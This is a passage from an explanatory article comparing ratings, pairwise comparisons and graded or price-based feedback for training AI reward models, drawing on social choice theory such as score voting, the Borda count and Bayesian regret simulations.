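# Score Voting and Pairwise Comparison as Ways of Collecting Human Feedback for AI

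## What are people asked, and how does training use their answers?

Human feedback, in AI development, means people's judgments of what a model produces. Developers rely on it where no program can check the answer. A script can test whether code runs, but it can't determine which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. Annotators, the people who supply these judgments, can answer in two basic ways. They can give each response (one output of a language model to a given prompt) a number, as voters do under score voting, where every voter scores every candidate and the highest total wins. Or they can make a pairwise comparison, picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. The choice between these formats determines what a training method can learn from people and whose preferences prevail when people disagree.

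The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's version for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, became the template for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate them.
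2. The model produces several responses to each of many prompts, and annotators judge them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number.
3. The language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the scores rise. A penalty for drifting too far from the step 1 model limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

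The question put to annotators in step 2 matters because the reward model replaces the annotators in step 3, and training from then on lacks any information their answers didn't record.

### Four ways of asking

Suppose an annotator reads four responses to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, and would score them 7, 5, 5 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Here is what each of the four common formats would record of that opinion.

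| Format | The question | What it records | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is this response, from 1 to 7? | A 7, B 5, C 5, D 2 | Any preference between B and C too small for the scale |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two is better? | A beats B, C and D; B and C beat D; B against C is a tie or a forced choice | The size of every gap, and whether any of the four is good |
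| Ranking | What is the order, best to worst? | A, then B and C, then D | The same as pairwise comparison |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and by how much? | A is better than B and much better than D | Whether any of the four is good |

If the annotator lowered all four ratings by one, to 6, 4, 4 and 1, the graded comparisons would stay the same. If the ratings were narrowed to 3, 2, 2 and 1, the ranking and the plain comparisons would also stay the same, even though the annotator now rates all four poorly.

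Pairwise comparisons and rankings are ordinal data, which give only an order. Ratings are cardinal data, which also measure how large the differences are, provided that annotators use the scale evenly. Graded comparisons are in between, because they roughly measure the difference between two responses, but not how good either one is on its own.

Ratings also lose information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses on five-point scales and then compare them on six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The two sets of answers mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness ratings and the graded preference. But when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. That figure probably overstates the effect,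 because annotators could not call a tie and the researchers kept only the three most similar of three to five answers per pair. If annotators had chosen between the two "slightly better" options at random, the three kept answers would have favored the same response a quarter of the time with three annotators, and always with five. Still, two responses that are both rated 5 may not be equally good.

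### A ballot and a rule

In *Range voting*, the mathematician Warren Smith (2000) defines score voting, which is also called range voting. In an election with c candidates, each voter gives every candidate a number between −1 and 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A different scale, such as 1 to 7, works the same way, and so does taking the average instead of the total, as long as every voter scores every candidate.

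Smith's definition has two parts, a set of allowed ballots and a rule for combining them, and several familiar voting systems share the rule. They all add the ballots and pick the highest total, and they differ only in what a voter may write down. The annotator above could vote as follows:

- Plurality allows a single 1 and zeros elsewhere: A gets 1, the others nothing.
- Approval voting allows only 1 or −1 for each option: perhaps 1 for A, B and C, and −1 for D.
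- The Borda count requires the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference: 3 for A, 2 and 1 for B and C in some order, 0 for D.
- Score voting allows any numbers in the range. Stretching the 1–7 scale over the range from −1 to 1 gives 1 for A, 1/3 for B and C, and −2/3 for D.

Smith argues that score voting is the best system of this additive kind, an argument that belongs with the question of disagreement. In data collection, the type of ballot doesn't determine the rule for using the answers. Developers of an RLHF pipeline can collect numerical ratings without using their sum or average to decide anything. A common example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023 in which the language model GPT-4 rated the responses instead of people. Developers take a high-rated and a low-rated response to the same prompt, label one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train on the pair, so they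 use the ratings only to create comparisons. When Wang and colleagues converted human ratings this way, their early results were worse than those from comparisons that annotators had made directly. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time are not thinking about which they would choose.

### Two training objectives

With ratings, training has a target number. If an annotator gave a response the rating s and the reward model outputs r, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the squared error:

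loss = (r − s)²

Training on raw ratings with squared error aggregates them by averaging. If three annotators rate the same response 7, 5 and 3, the single output with the smallest total squared error is 5, their mean. A developer who trains this way therefore uses both the ballot and the averaging of score voting, perhaps without thinking of it as a vote.

A comparison supplies no target number, only a winner. To get scores out of it, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

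P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to predict who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

The reward model's outputs play the part of the hidden scores, and the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

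loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

If the reward model scores A one point above B and the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's, even after B's passes A's. When annotators disagree, the scores settle at the gap that best fits how they split. If 73% prefer A to B, for example, that gap is 1. The units are therefore log odds of being chosen, not points on a rating scale, and they may or may not also measure strength of preference. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own written answers averaged 0.

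Graded comparisons can use the same loss, weighted by the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a pair marked "much better" counts as much as three copies of that pair marked "slightly better". They trained their best reward model first on ratings with squared error, then on graded comparisons with this weighted loss.

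### How comparisons became the default

Christiano, Leike and colleagues were the first to scale up this kind of training, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. People could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. The researchers say they asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks and on goals with no obvious measure, such as doing a backflip.

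Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on the website Arbital, describes why it is hard for a rater to score an action on its own. The right number depends on what the system is capable of and what else it might have done, and a rater often has no absolute sense of how good an option is. Showing the rater an alternative gives them something to judge it against.

This is plausible, but it is a report of experience, and the paper did not measure people's consistency. In its experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then trained one reward predictor on comparisons and another on the exact totals with squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than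 a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better. So even flawless scores can make a poor training target when their scale is awkward, but the experiment did not test whether human scores are flawed.

InstructGPT applied the same preference for comparisons to language models, but used rankings to collect many comparisons at once. OpenAI had its annotators, a team of about 40 contractors, rank between 4 and 9 responses per prompt instead of showing them one pair at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. This step used about 33,000 prompts.

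Those comparisons are far from independent, because they all come from one ranking. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of comparisons, so that a prompt with 36 pairs did not outweigh a prompt with 6. This also took less computation, since the reward model had to process each response only once.

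The same annotators also rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contained made-up information or harmful advice. OpenAI used none of these answers in the reward model's loss. It used the ratings for evaluation, to compare InstructGPT with models trained on public collections of language tasks. Even there, the main measure was how often annotators preferred one model's output to another's.

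### What developers collect now

Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that almost everyone still trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The August 2026 survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* likewise finds that most large pipelines rely mainly on two-way preference labels.

Annotators and users see a wider variety of screens than one would guess from the training data. Lambert lists side-by-side tests inside ChatGPT, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which has a tie button, and thumbs up or down, which is effectively a two-point rating scale. For its early Claude models, Anthropic had annotators compare responses on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one response.

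The leading companies publish little about how they collect feedback today. An unofficial Chinese copy of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, mentions crowd workers who help improve models by selecting preferences, but doesn't describe the question they answer. The main exception is the chipmaker NVIDIA, which released 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people judged each pair on the six-grade scale, from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three grades closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result, which is score voting's rule applied to comparative ballots. They trained their conventional reward models with the loss weighted by the strength of each preference.

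Other users of the same data discard the strength of the preference. The loader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* prepares the dataset for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. It marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected based only on whether the averaged preference is negative or positive, so a −3 and a −1 produce the same label.

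Scores for single responses have meanwhile returned at a different point in the process, where a model does the rating. In June 2026 NVIDIA released its Nemotron 3 Ultra model along with the reward model behind its RLHF. This reward model is itself a language model. According to the model card on the hosting service FriendliAI, it takes two candidate responses and produces a helpfulness score for each, plus a score for their ranking. The card does not make clear which format people used to teach it.

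### Three tests for a format

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose that feedback should be natural for people to give, informative about their preferences and values, and usable for aligning a system. They give examples of formats that fall short. Ranking neural networks by inspecting their weights would be usable in training, but no one could do it sensibly. Sorting responses alphabetically is easy and usable but reveals nothing about what people want. Free-form comments are natural and informative, but in 2024 they were not usable enough. That is less true now, as the 2026 survey covers several methods that train on written comments, mostly by using them to produce improved responses for the model to imitate, though Lambert notes that developers seldom use them extensively.

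Ratings and comparisons can both be used for training, each with its own loss function, but they differ in how natural the question is and how much information the answer carries. In Christiano's experience, comparisons are the more natural question. Ratings record how good each response is and how far apart they are, but which format is more informative depends on what a developer wants to know. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* includes an analysis of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data in which plain two-way preferences carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' pooled preference, and scores and written comments added only a little. However, this is the task on which preference labels should do best. The survey concludes that neither a two-way label nor a single number is enough to find the step where a chain of reasoning goes wrong.

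## When people disagree, do averaged scores choose better than aggregated comparisons?

Suppose three annotators rate two responses from 0 to 10. Two of them give A a 6 and B a 5. The third gives A a 0 and B a 10. If a developer asks them which response is better, A wins by two votes to one. If the developer averages their ratings, B wins by 6.7 to 4.

The dissenter may be a doctor who noticed that A recommends a dangerous dose, or someone who rates everything either 0 or 10. Most people would want the doctor to prevail, but the second person's ten-point gap may mean no more than everyone else's one-point gaps. The ratings are the same in both cases. Averaging makes sense if a point means roughly the same thing to each person, and the best-known argument for score voting depends on that assumption.

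### The case for averaging

Smith defines the best candidate as the one with the highest total utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. If 51% of voters think A is better by 1 unit and 49% think B is better by 97, a majority vote elects A, which Smith counts as a mistake. He judges voting rules by their Bayesian regret, the average total utility lost because a rule did not choose the best candidate.

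Nobody can observe real voters' utilities, so Smith simulated elections:

1. The program gives every voter a random utility for every candidate.
2. The voters turn their utilities into ballots, either honestly or strategically.
3. Each voting rule picks a winner.
4. The program subtracts the winner's total utility from the best candidate's total.

Smith tested 144 settings, combining six electorate sizes from 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates, and six ways of generating utilities. He later wrote of 720 settings, but the paper lists 144. For each setting, he averaged the result over at least 666,666 elections. Score voting had the lowest regret, or tied for it, in every setting, with both honest and strategic voters.

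The table shows some of his results for five candidates and utilities between 0 and 1. Condorcet methods elect the candidate who beats every other candidate in majority comparisons, if there is one, and differ in what they do when there isn't. The method in the table then elects the candidate who would become such a winner with the fewest votes reversed.

| Rule | Honest, 20 voters | Strategic, 20 voters | Honest but poorly informed, 200 voters |
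|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 0.05 | 0.32 | 3.49 |
| Borda count | 0.13 | 0.70 | 3.55 |
| Condorcet method | 0.22 | 0.86 | 3.62 |
| Plurality | 0.49 | 0.92 | 3.86 |
| Random winner | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.75 |

For the last column, Smith added large random errors to voters' estimates of their own utilities. Score voting still came first, but Borda's regret was less than 2% higher than score voting's, whereas with well-informed voters it was 2.6 times as high. If annotators work quickly or outside their expertise, the choice of rule may matter much less than the quality of their judgments.

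Smith also argues on theoretical grounds that score voting is the best of the rules that add up ballots. A strategic voter in a large election cares most about the two frontrunners, because they are by far the most likely to tie. In a three-way Borda election, a voter who puts an outsider first has to shrink the gap between the frontrunners from two points to one. Under score voting, the same voter can give the maximum to both the outsider and the preferred frontrunner, and the minimum to the other frontrunner. Smith proved that, under some further conditions, only score voting lets strategic voters do this. However, the argument depends on polls and frontrunners, which annotators don't have.

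In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required a rule to work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options using only people's preferences between those two. His impossibility theorem shows that only a dictatorship, where one person's ranking always prevails, meets all these conditions. One might expect this result to rule out any claim of a best system.

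Smith answers that the theorem is about rankings, and score ballots contain more information. Suppose two voters give X, Y and Z the scores 0, 1, 2 and 0, 3, 1. Y beats Z by 4 to 3. If their scores change to 0, 1, 3 and 0, 2, 1, Z beats Y by 4 to 3, although neither voter's ranking has changed. A rule that uses only rankings could not respond to this change. But Smith's answer holds only if voters score each option on a fixed scale. If they adjust their scores to the options available, adding a third option can change the result between the first two.

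### How much depends on the simulated voters

Smith's honest voters rescale their scores, giving their favorite the maximum, their least favorite the minimum, and the others proportional scores in between. With two candidates, this is the same as a majority vote, so all the serious rules tied. In the opening example, such voters would put A and B at opposite ends of the scale, and A would win by two to one. The simulations therefore show no advantage for ratings over comparisons for a single pair. B wins only if annotators don't stretch their ratings to fill the scale and the developer treats everyone's points as equal.

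This equality holds automatically in the simulations because the program draws everyone's utilities in the same units, but there is no agreed way to check it for real people. *Bayesian regret (executive summary)*, a page on the website of a group that Smith co-founded, argues that the method would be valid even if nobody could measure utility. That may be true of its results for simulated electorates, but a developer has to work with ratings from real people.

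One response is to impose the same range on everyone. Smith (2008), in *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting*, credits the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens with deriving a form of score voting from axioms in 1999. Their rule, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. This treats people equally without requiring a measure of who cares more. It also elects A in the opening example.

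The model of voters' utilities also matters. In the same paper, Smith proved that score voting beats every ranking-based rule in three-candidate elections if each voter's utility for each candidate is drawn independently from a bell curve. The Borda count is the best ranking-based rule in that model.

However, Smith also proved, in *Best voting systems in D-dimensional politics models* (2008), that Condorcet methods win in a different model. Voters and candidates are points in a space of political positions, and a voter's utility falls with distance from the candidate. If there are enough voters, spread symmetrically in all directions around a center, the candidate nearest the center wins every majority comparison and also has the highest total utility. Condorcet methods then have no regret, while score voting elects the wrong candidate for some sets of candidates. Score voting makes these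 mistakes because voters rescale their utilities. Adding the unscaled utilities would pick the best candidate by definition.

This result did not appear in Smith's earlier simulations because they based utility on agreement over issues rather than on distance. He also showed that the result is fragile, because if the electorate is stretched even slightly in one direction, score voting does better for some candidate line-ups and utilities. On a mailing list, Smith warned that his results for such models seem to be sensitive to how the model is defined.

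Jameson Quinn, a statistician, later ran simulations with voters who belong to clusters with similar views and care about some issues more than others. The Center for Election Science publishes Quinn's method, which converts regret to a percentage, where 100% means always choosing the best candidate and 0% means choosing at random. On that scale, with the honest voters in the table's first column, score voting would get 97%, Borda 91% and the Condorcet method 85%.

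In *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, a discussion on the Center's forum, Kearns (2017) noted that a Condorcet method did extremely well in Quinn's simulations but not in Smith's. Quinn replied that Smith had picked the two frontrunners arbitrarily, while Quinn's newer program picked them using simulated polls. The choice of frontrunners makes a large difference when voters are strategic, because under a Condorcet method they rank one frontrunner first and the other last. In Smith's large elections, one of those two candidates always won, so the strategic column probably makes Condorcet methods look worse than they are. Smith agreed that Quinn's changes sounded like improvements.

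Others have reached different conclusions. Darlington's *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (2018) reports that minimax, a Condorcet method, clearly won five very different simulation studies. Wolk and Quinn recommend STAR voting, which uses total scores to choose two finalists and then elects the one that more voters scored higher. The opening example has only two responses, so both are finalists under STAR, and A wins because more people scored it higher. The simulations give good reason to think that strength of preference can be useful, but not that averaging is best for every group.

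### What comparison training does with disagreement

Comparisons also need a rule to combine them, and different rules can choose different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences go in a circle. The Borda count elects C. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority, elects B. Average scores can't go in a circle, because each option gets a single number.

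Developers who train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss are using one of these rules, whether or not they mean to. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues set out a theorem that such training ranks responses by Borda count, under these conditions:

- The comparisons concern one prompt, and both responses in each pair come independently from the same pool.
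- There are enough comparisons to know exactly what share of people prefer each response to each other one.
- The model can give each response any score without affecting the others.
- The best-fitting scores are finite, which fails if, for example, one response wins every comparison.

A response's Borda score here is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the pool. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher fitted score always means a higher predicted win rate, so responses that win more often get higher fitted scores. This holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

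With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote. In the opening example, training would put A ahead of B by 0.69, the natural logarithm of the two-to-one vote ratio. With more responses, Borda tends to favor those that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that this rewards blandness. Averaged ratings can favor a divisive response if its supporters like it enough.

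Many developers depart from the theorem by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, so a 52–48 split counts the same as a unanimous one. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

A reward model also can't set each response's score independently, because the same parameters produce them all. Ge and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that training such a model on comparisons can rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so training can get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit the rest better. Averaged ratings would avoid this problem if each annotator's ratings were also a weighted sum of those features. The average would then be a weighted sum of them too, and a squared-error fit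 to enough complete data would recover it exactly.

Halpern and colleagues also report limits on how much utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. The limits depend on how decisive annotators are, meaning how reliably they pick the response they find better when the gap is small. Very decisive annotators give nearly the same answer whether they care a little or a lot. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and η measures decisiveness, the best available response can have about η times the average utility of the Borda winner. The worst-case ratio could be larger, but at most on the order of η². When η is large, no rule that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio much below η/2. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

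### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and the Borda count is sensitive to them. Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer A to B. Now add B′, a rewording of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. The 52 rank the responses A, B, B′, and the other 48 rank them B, B′, A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the totals are:

- A: 52 × 2 = 104
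- B: 52 × 1 + 48 × 2 = 148
- B′: 48 × 1 = 48

Adding B′, a rewording of B, to the pool moves B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The order of the Bradley–Terry scores also reverses if people compare every pair equally often. A leads by 0.08 when the pool contains only A and B, but B leads by 0.66 once B′ is added. The number of rewordings in the pool depends on how a developer samples responses, not on what people want.

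Averaged ratings of A and B stay the same when B′ is added, as long as people don't rescale their ratings to fit the responses they see. If they do, ratings can fail in the same way. Suppose everyone gives their favorite a 10 and their least favorite a 0. With two responses, A averages 5.2 and B averages 4.8. When B′ becomes the least favorite of A's supporters, they might raise B to 1, which brings B's average to 5.32, above A's 5.2. An annotator who rates responses one at a time, against written descriptions of each score, has less reason to rescale than one who sees them side by side.

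Developers can also make training on comparisons robust to near-duplicates by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbors. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, proved this, but developers first have to decide how to measure the distance between two responses.

### Exaggerated ratings

Averaging scores gives people a reason to exaggerate. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to the 3 the evaluator wants. The median, or middle rating, is 6 in both cases. If people only want the result to be close to the rating they think is right, no one can gain by misreporting when the median is used.

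But the median also gives no extra weight to sincere strong feelings. In the opening example, A's median is 6 and B's is 5, so A wins and the doctor's warning has no effect. Smith found that medians do better than averages in one contrived model, where the strategic voters are all on one side, but not in simulations with strategic voters on all sides.

People can manipulate comparisons too. In the example with B′, A's 52 supporters could pretend to prefer B′ to B. The Borda totals would then be 104 for A, 100 for B′ and 96 for B, and A would win.

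Paid annotators probably have little motive to exaggerate their scores. They usually don't know what others have answered, and their pay doesn't depend on which response the model learns to prefer. If the company checks annotators against each other, they could even lose work for giving an extreme rating. Exaggeration is a more realistic worry when raters care about the outcome, such as supporters of a company voting on a public leaderboard or activists rating answers about abortion. In ordinary contract work, the more likely problem is that some people habitually use the ends of the scale more than others, even when their opinions are no stronger.

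### Annotators are not an electorate

In Smith's elections every voter scores every candidate, but in RLHF a few people judge a tiny share of the responses a model could give. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the reward model has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and people who weren't asked. NVIDIA has only three to five judges per pair, and when an item has one judge, there are no separate judgments of that item to combine. The reward model combines people's views indirectly, by learning from their judgments of different but similar items.

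This is a bigger problem for ratings than for comparisons. A habit of scoring generously cancels out when one person rates both responses, but not when different people do. Suppose a developer in the opening example gets one rating of A from one annotator and one rating of B from another, both chosen at random. The ratings are equally likely to be 6 for A and 5 for B, 6 and 10, or 0 and 5. Averaging across many similar items would still favor B, but the ratings for any one item are weak evidence.

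Quality control can also remove strong dissent before the scores are averaged. If four annotators slightly prefer A and a fifth strongly prefers B, NVIDIA's practice of keeping only the three closest grades discards the fifth opinion. That is sensible if the fifth person misread the question, but not if they knew more than the others, as a doctor might about a medical question.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making aggregation a separate, deliberate step, and describe an ordinal and a cardinal way to do it. In the ordinal version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and the developer chooses a voting rule to combine the rankings into one. The reward model learns from the combined ranking. In the cardinal version, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, uses it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the people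 the AI system will affect, and combines those ratings into the reward, for example by averaging.

The cardinal version could correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators, which neither ratings nor comparisons do by themselves, but only if its predictions are accurate for people unlike those annotators. The paper does not choose between the two proposals or settle on a feedback format, and it suggests letting evaluators pick their own. Even in the cardinal version, people may give only rankings, and the model then supplies the numbers. Those numbers can represent strength of preference only if that strength can be inferred from rankings.

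## Can comparisons show how much better one response is?

Strength of preference matters even when only one person's opinion counts. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model whose answers differ on three prompts. Version 1 corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer. Version 2 leaves the error in but words the other two answers slightly better. Version 2 wins two of the three comparisons, yet most developers would release version 1.

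Training constantly involves trade-offs like this, because a change that improves one answer can worsen another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

Their main theorem is that no training method that uses only plain comparisons can find the best available model for every possible set of preferences. The proof is short:

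1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to one prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers model 1 overall, and the other prefers model 2.
3. Both developers answer every comparison in the same way, so they produce identical data, and any method must choose the same model for both.
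4. One of them therefore gets the wrong model.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. But the theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often comparisons lead to the wrong model in practice.

### Do win rates measure strength?

The usual reply is that the Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer a response from how often it wins. If people's choices are partly random, the developer who cares more about the medical prompt should pick the better medical answer more consistently. The two developers in the proof would then produce different data, and with enough repeated comparisons a reward model could recover how much each cares.

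Whitfill and Slocum answer that a high win rate doesn't mean a difference is important. Almost everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. In both cases the better response wins nearly every time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value.

Win rates can make a minor improvement look larger than a major one. Suppose half of annotators notice a subtle medical error and choose the correct response, while the other half miss it and guess. The correct response then wins 75% of the time, which gives it a lead of 1.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A spelling correction that wins 99% of the time gets a lead of 4.6.

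Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, and a response that wins once could have a true win rate of 55% or 99%. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, though in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) consider it hard to infer preference strength reliably this way. Even a perfect estimate of the win rate would not solve the spelling problem.

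Whitfill and Slocum also offer statistical evidence against Bradley–Terry, but it is weaker than their example. They asked annotators directly how strong their preferences were, and the answers did not follow the bell-shaped logistic curve that they say Bradley–Terry implies. However, Bradley–Terry assumes that curve for the randomness in people's choices, not for how the gap between responses varies from pair to pair. They also found that a model trained on the direct answers predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. But the first model had been trained to minimize that error. A model that always predicted no gap might also have had less error than one that made large, confident predictions.

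### Asking for a price

Their remedy is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. At any higher price, the annotator would rather keep the money and accept the worse response. Training then fits the gap between the two scores to the amount w:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

If an annotator would pay $5 for the medical correction and 20 cents for each improvement in wording, version 1 of the model wins by $5 to 40 cents. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a response rated 5 is not necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. They divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, a measure of how widely they vary, so that people who name high prices don't dominate. They prove that the method finds the best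 available model if there is enough data, each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator, and the value of a model is the sum of the values of its responses.

This is an argument for cardinal data, but not for rating responses one at a time. A developer needs to know the gaps between responses to the same prompt, in units that mean the same thing on every prompt, but not how good each response is on its own. Adding 10 to the scores of every response to one prompt, for example, doesn't change which model is best. Ratings could supply those gaps too, but on a scale from 1 to 7, the medical correction could count for at most six times as much as a one-point improvement in wording.

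Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments from five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena and a public Anthropic dataset. The annotators reported that naming a price made each item take roughly 6–10% longer. In one pair, an annotator valued a full answer about data structures 6.34 more than a response that read only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In another, a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was valued 0.13 more than a chattier one.

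### Does training on prices work better?

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether prices predict which model people prefer. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge each model as a whole. The annotators compared the responses, put prices on the differences between them and chose between the models. Ordinary DPO favored the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases, and a version of DPO fitted to the prices did so in 90.3%.

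The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so comparisons alone were usually enough. When the methods disagreed, prices were right 44 times and comparisons 16 times, counting both as right if the annotator liked the models equally. The advantage of prices may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded one that had given promising results.

Another experiment simulated preferences by having a reward model score pairs of responses. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on the exact gaps between scores and another copy only on which response scored higher, then used the same reward model to score the results. The copy trained on gaps raised its score 50% more than the other, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. No annotator can supply exact gaps, so this shows what strength of preference could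 add under ideal conditions.

The last experiment used the annotators' real answers and ordinary chatbot training. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favored the response that people preferred.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
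| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices seems to have made the model give more weight to substance and less to style, as intended. But the gains are modest, the researchers give no margins of error, and 51% is barely better than chance. The results also depend heavily on the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With a weaker penalty, training on prices scored 65% on all pairs and the other method scored 50%, but with a stronger penalty both scored 34%, which is worse than chance.

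The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and stated payments are not very different, and if annotators exaggerated every price by the same factor, training would be unaffected. A harder problem is that the annotators' prices may not reflect what the developer wants, which is what the theorem is about. For example, an annotator who will never use a medical answer may put a low price on correcting it. Nobody seems to have replied directly to the paper since its release in August 2025.

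Prices don't help when the value of a response depends on what the model does in other cases. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who care about a decision rule as a whole. For example, someone might want an automated system not to harm one group disproportionately, so the right decision in one case depends on the decisions in others. Flanigan and Si prove that some such priorities can't be detected from case-by-case comparisons. Similarly, a developer who wants a chatbot's political answers to be balanced overall can't put a price on one left-leaning answer without knowing what the other answers are.

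### Graded comparisons and ties

Graded comparisons are a compromise between plain comparisons and prices. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people often find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to give it a number, and that many datasets already include such answers. In the opening example, version 1 would be "much better" on one prompt and version 2 "slightly better" on two. If these grades count as 3 points and 1 point, as in NVIDIA's training loss, version 1 leads by 3 to 2. If version 2 also had slightly better wording on two more prompts, it would lead by 4 to 3, however serious the medical error.

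Finer grades can help training even if they don't measure importance. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Training then uses 75% as the target probability for that label and 50% for a tie. The researchers simulated such labels with a strong reward model, trained two small reward models on them, and measured the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models.

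| Labels available | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
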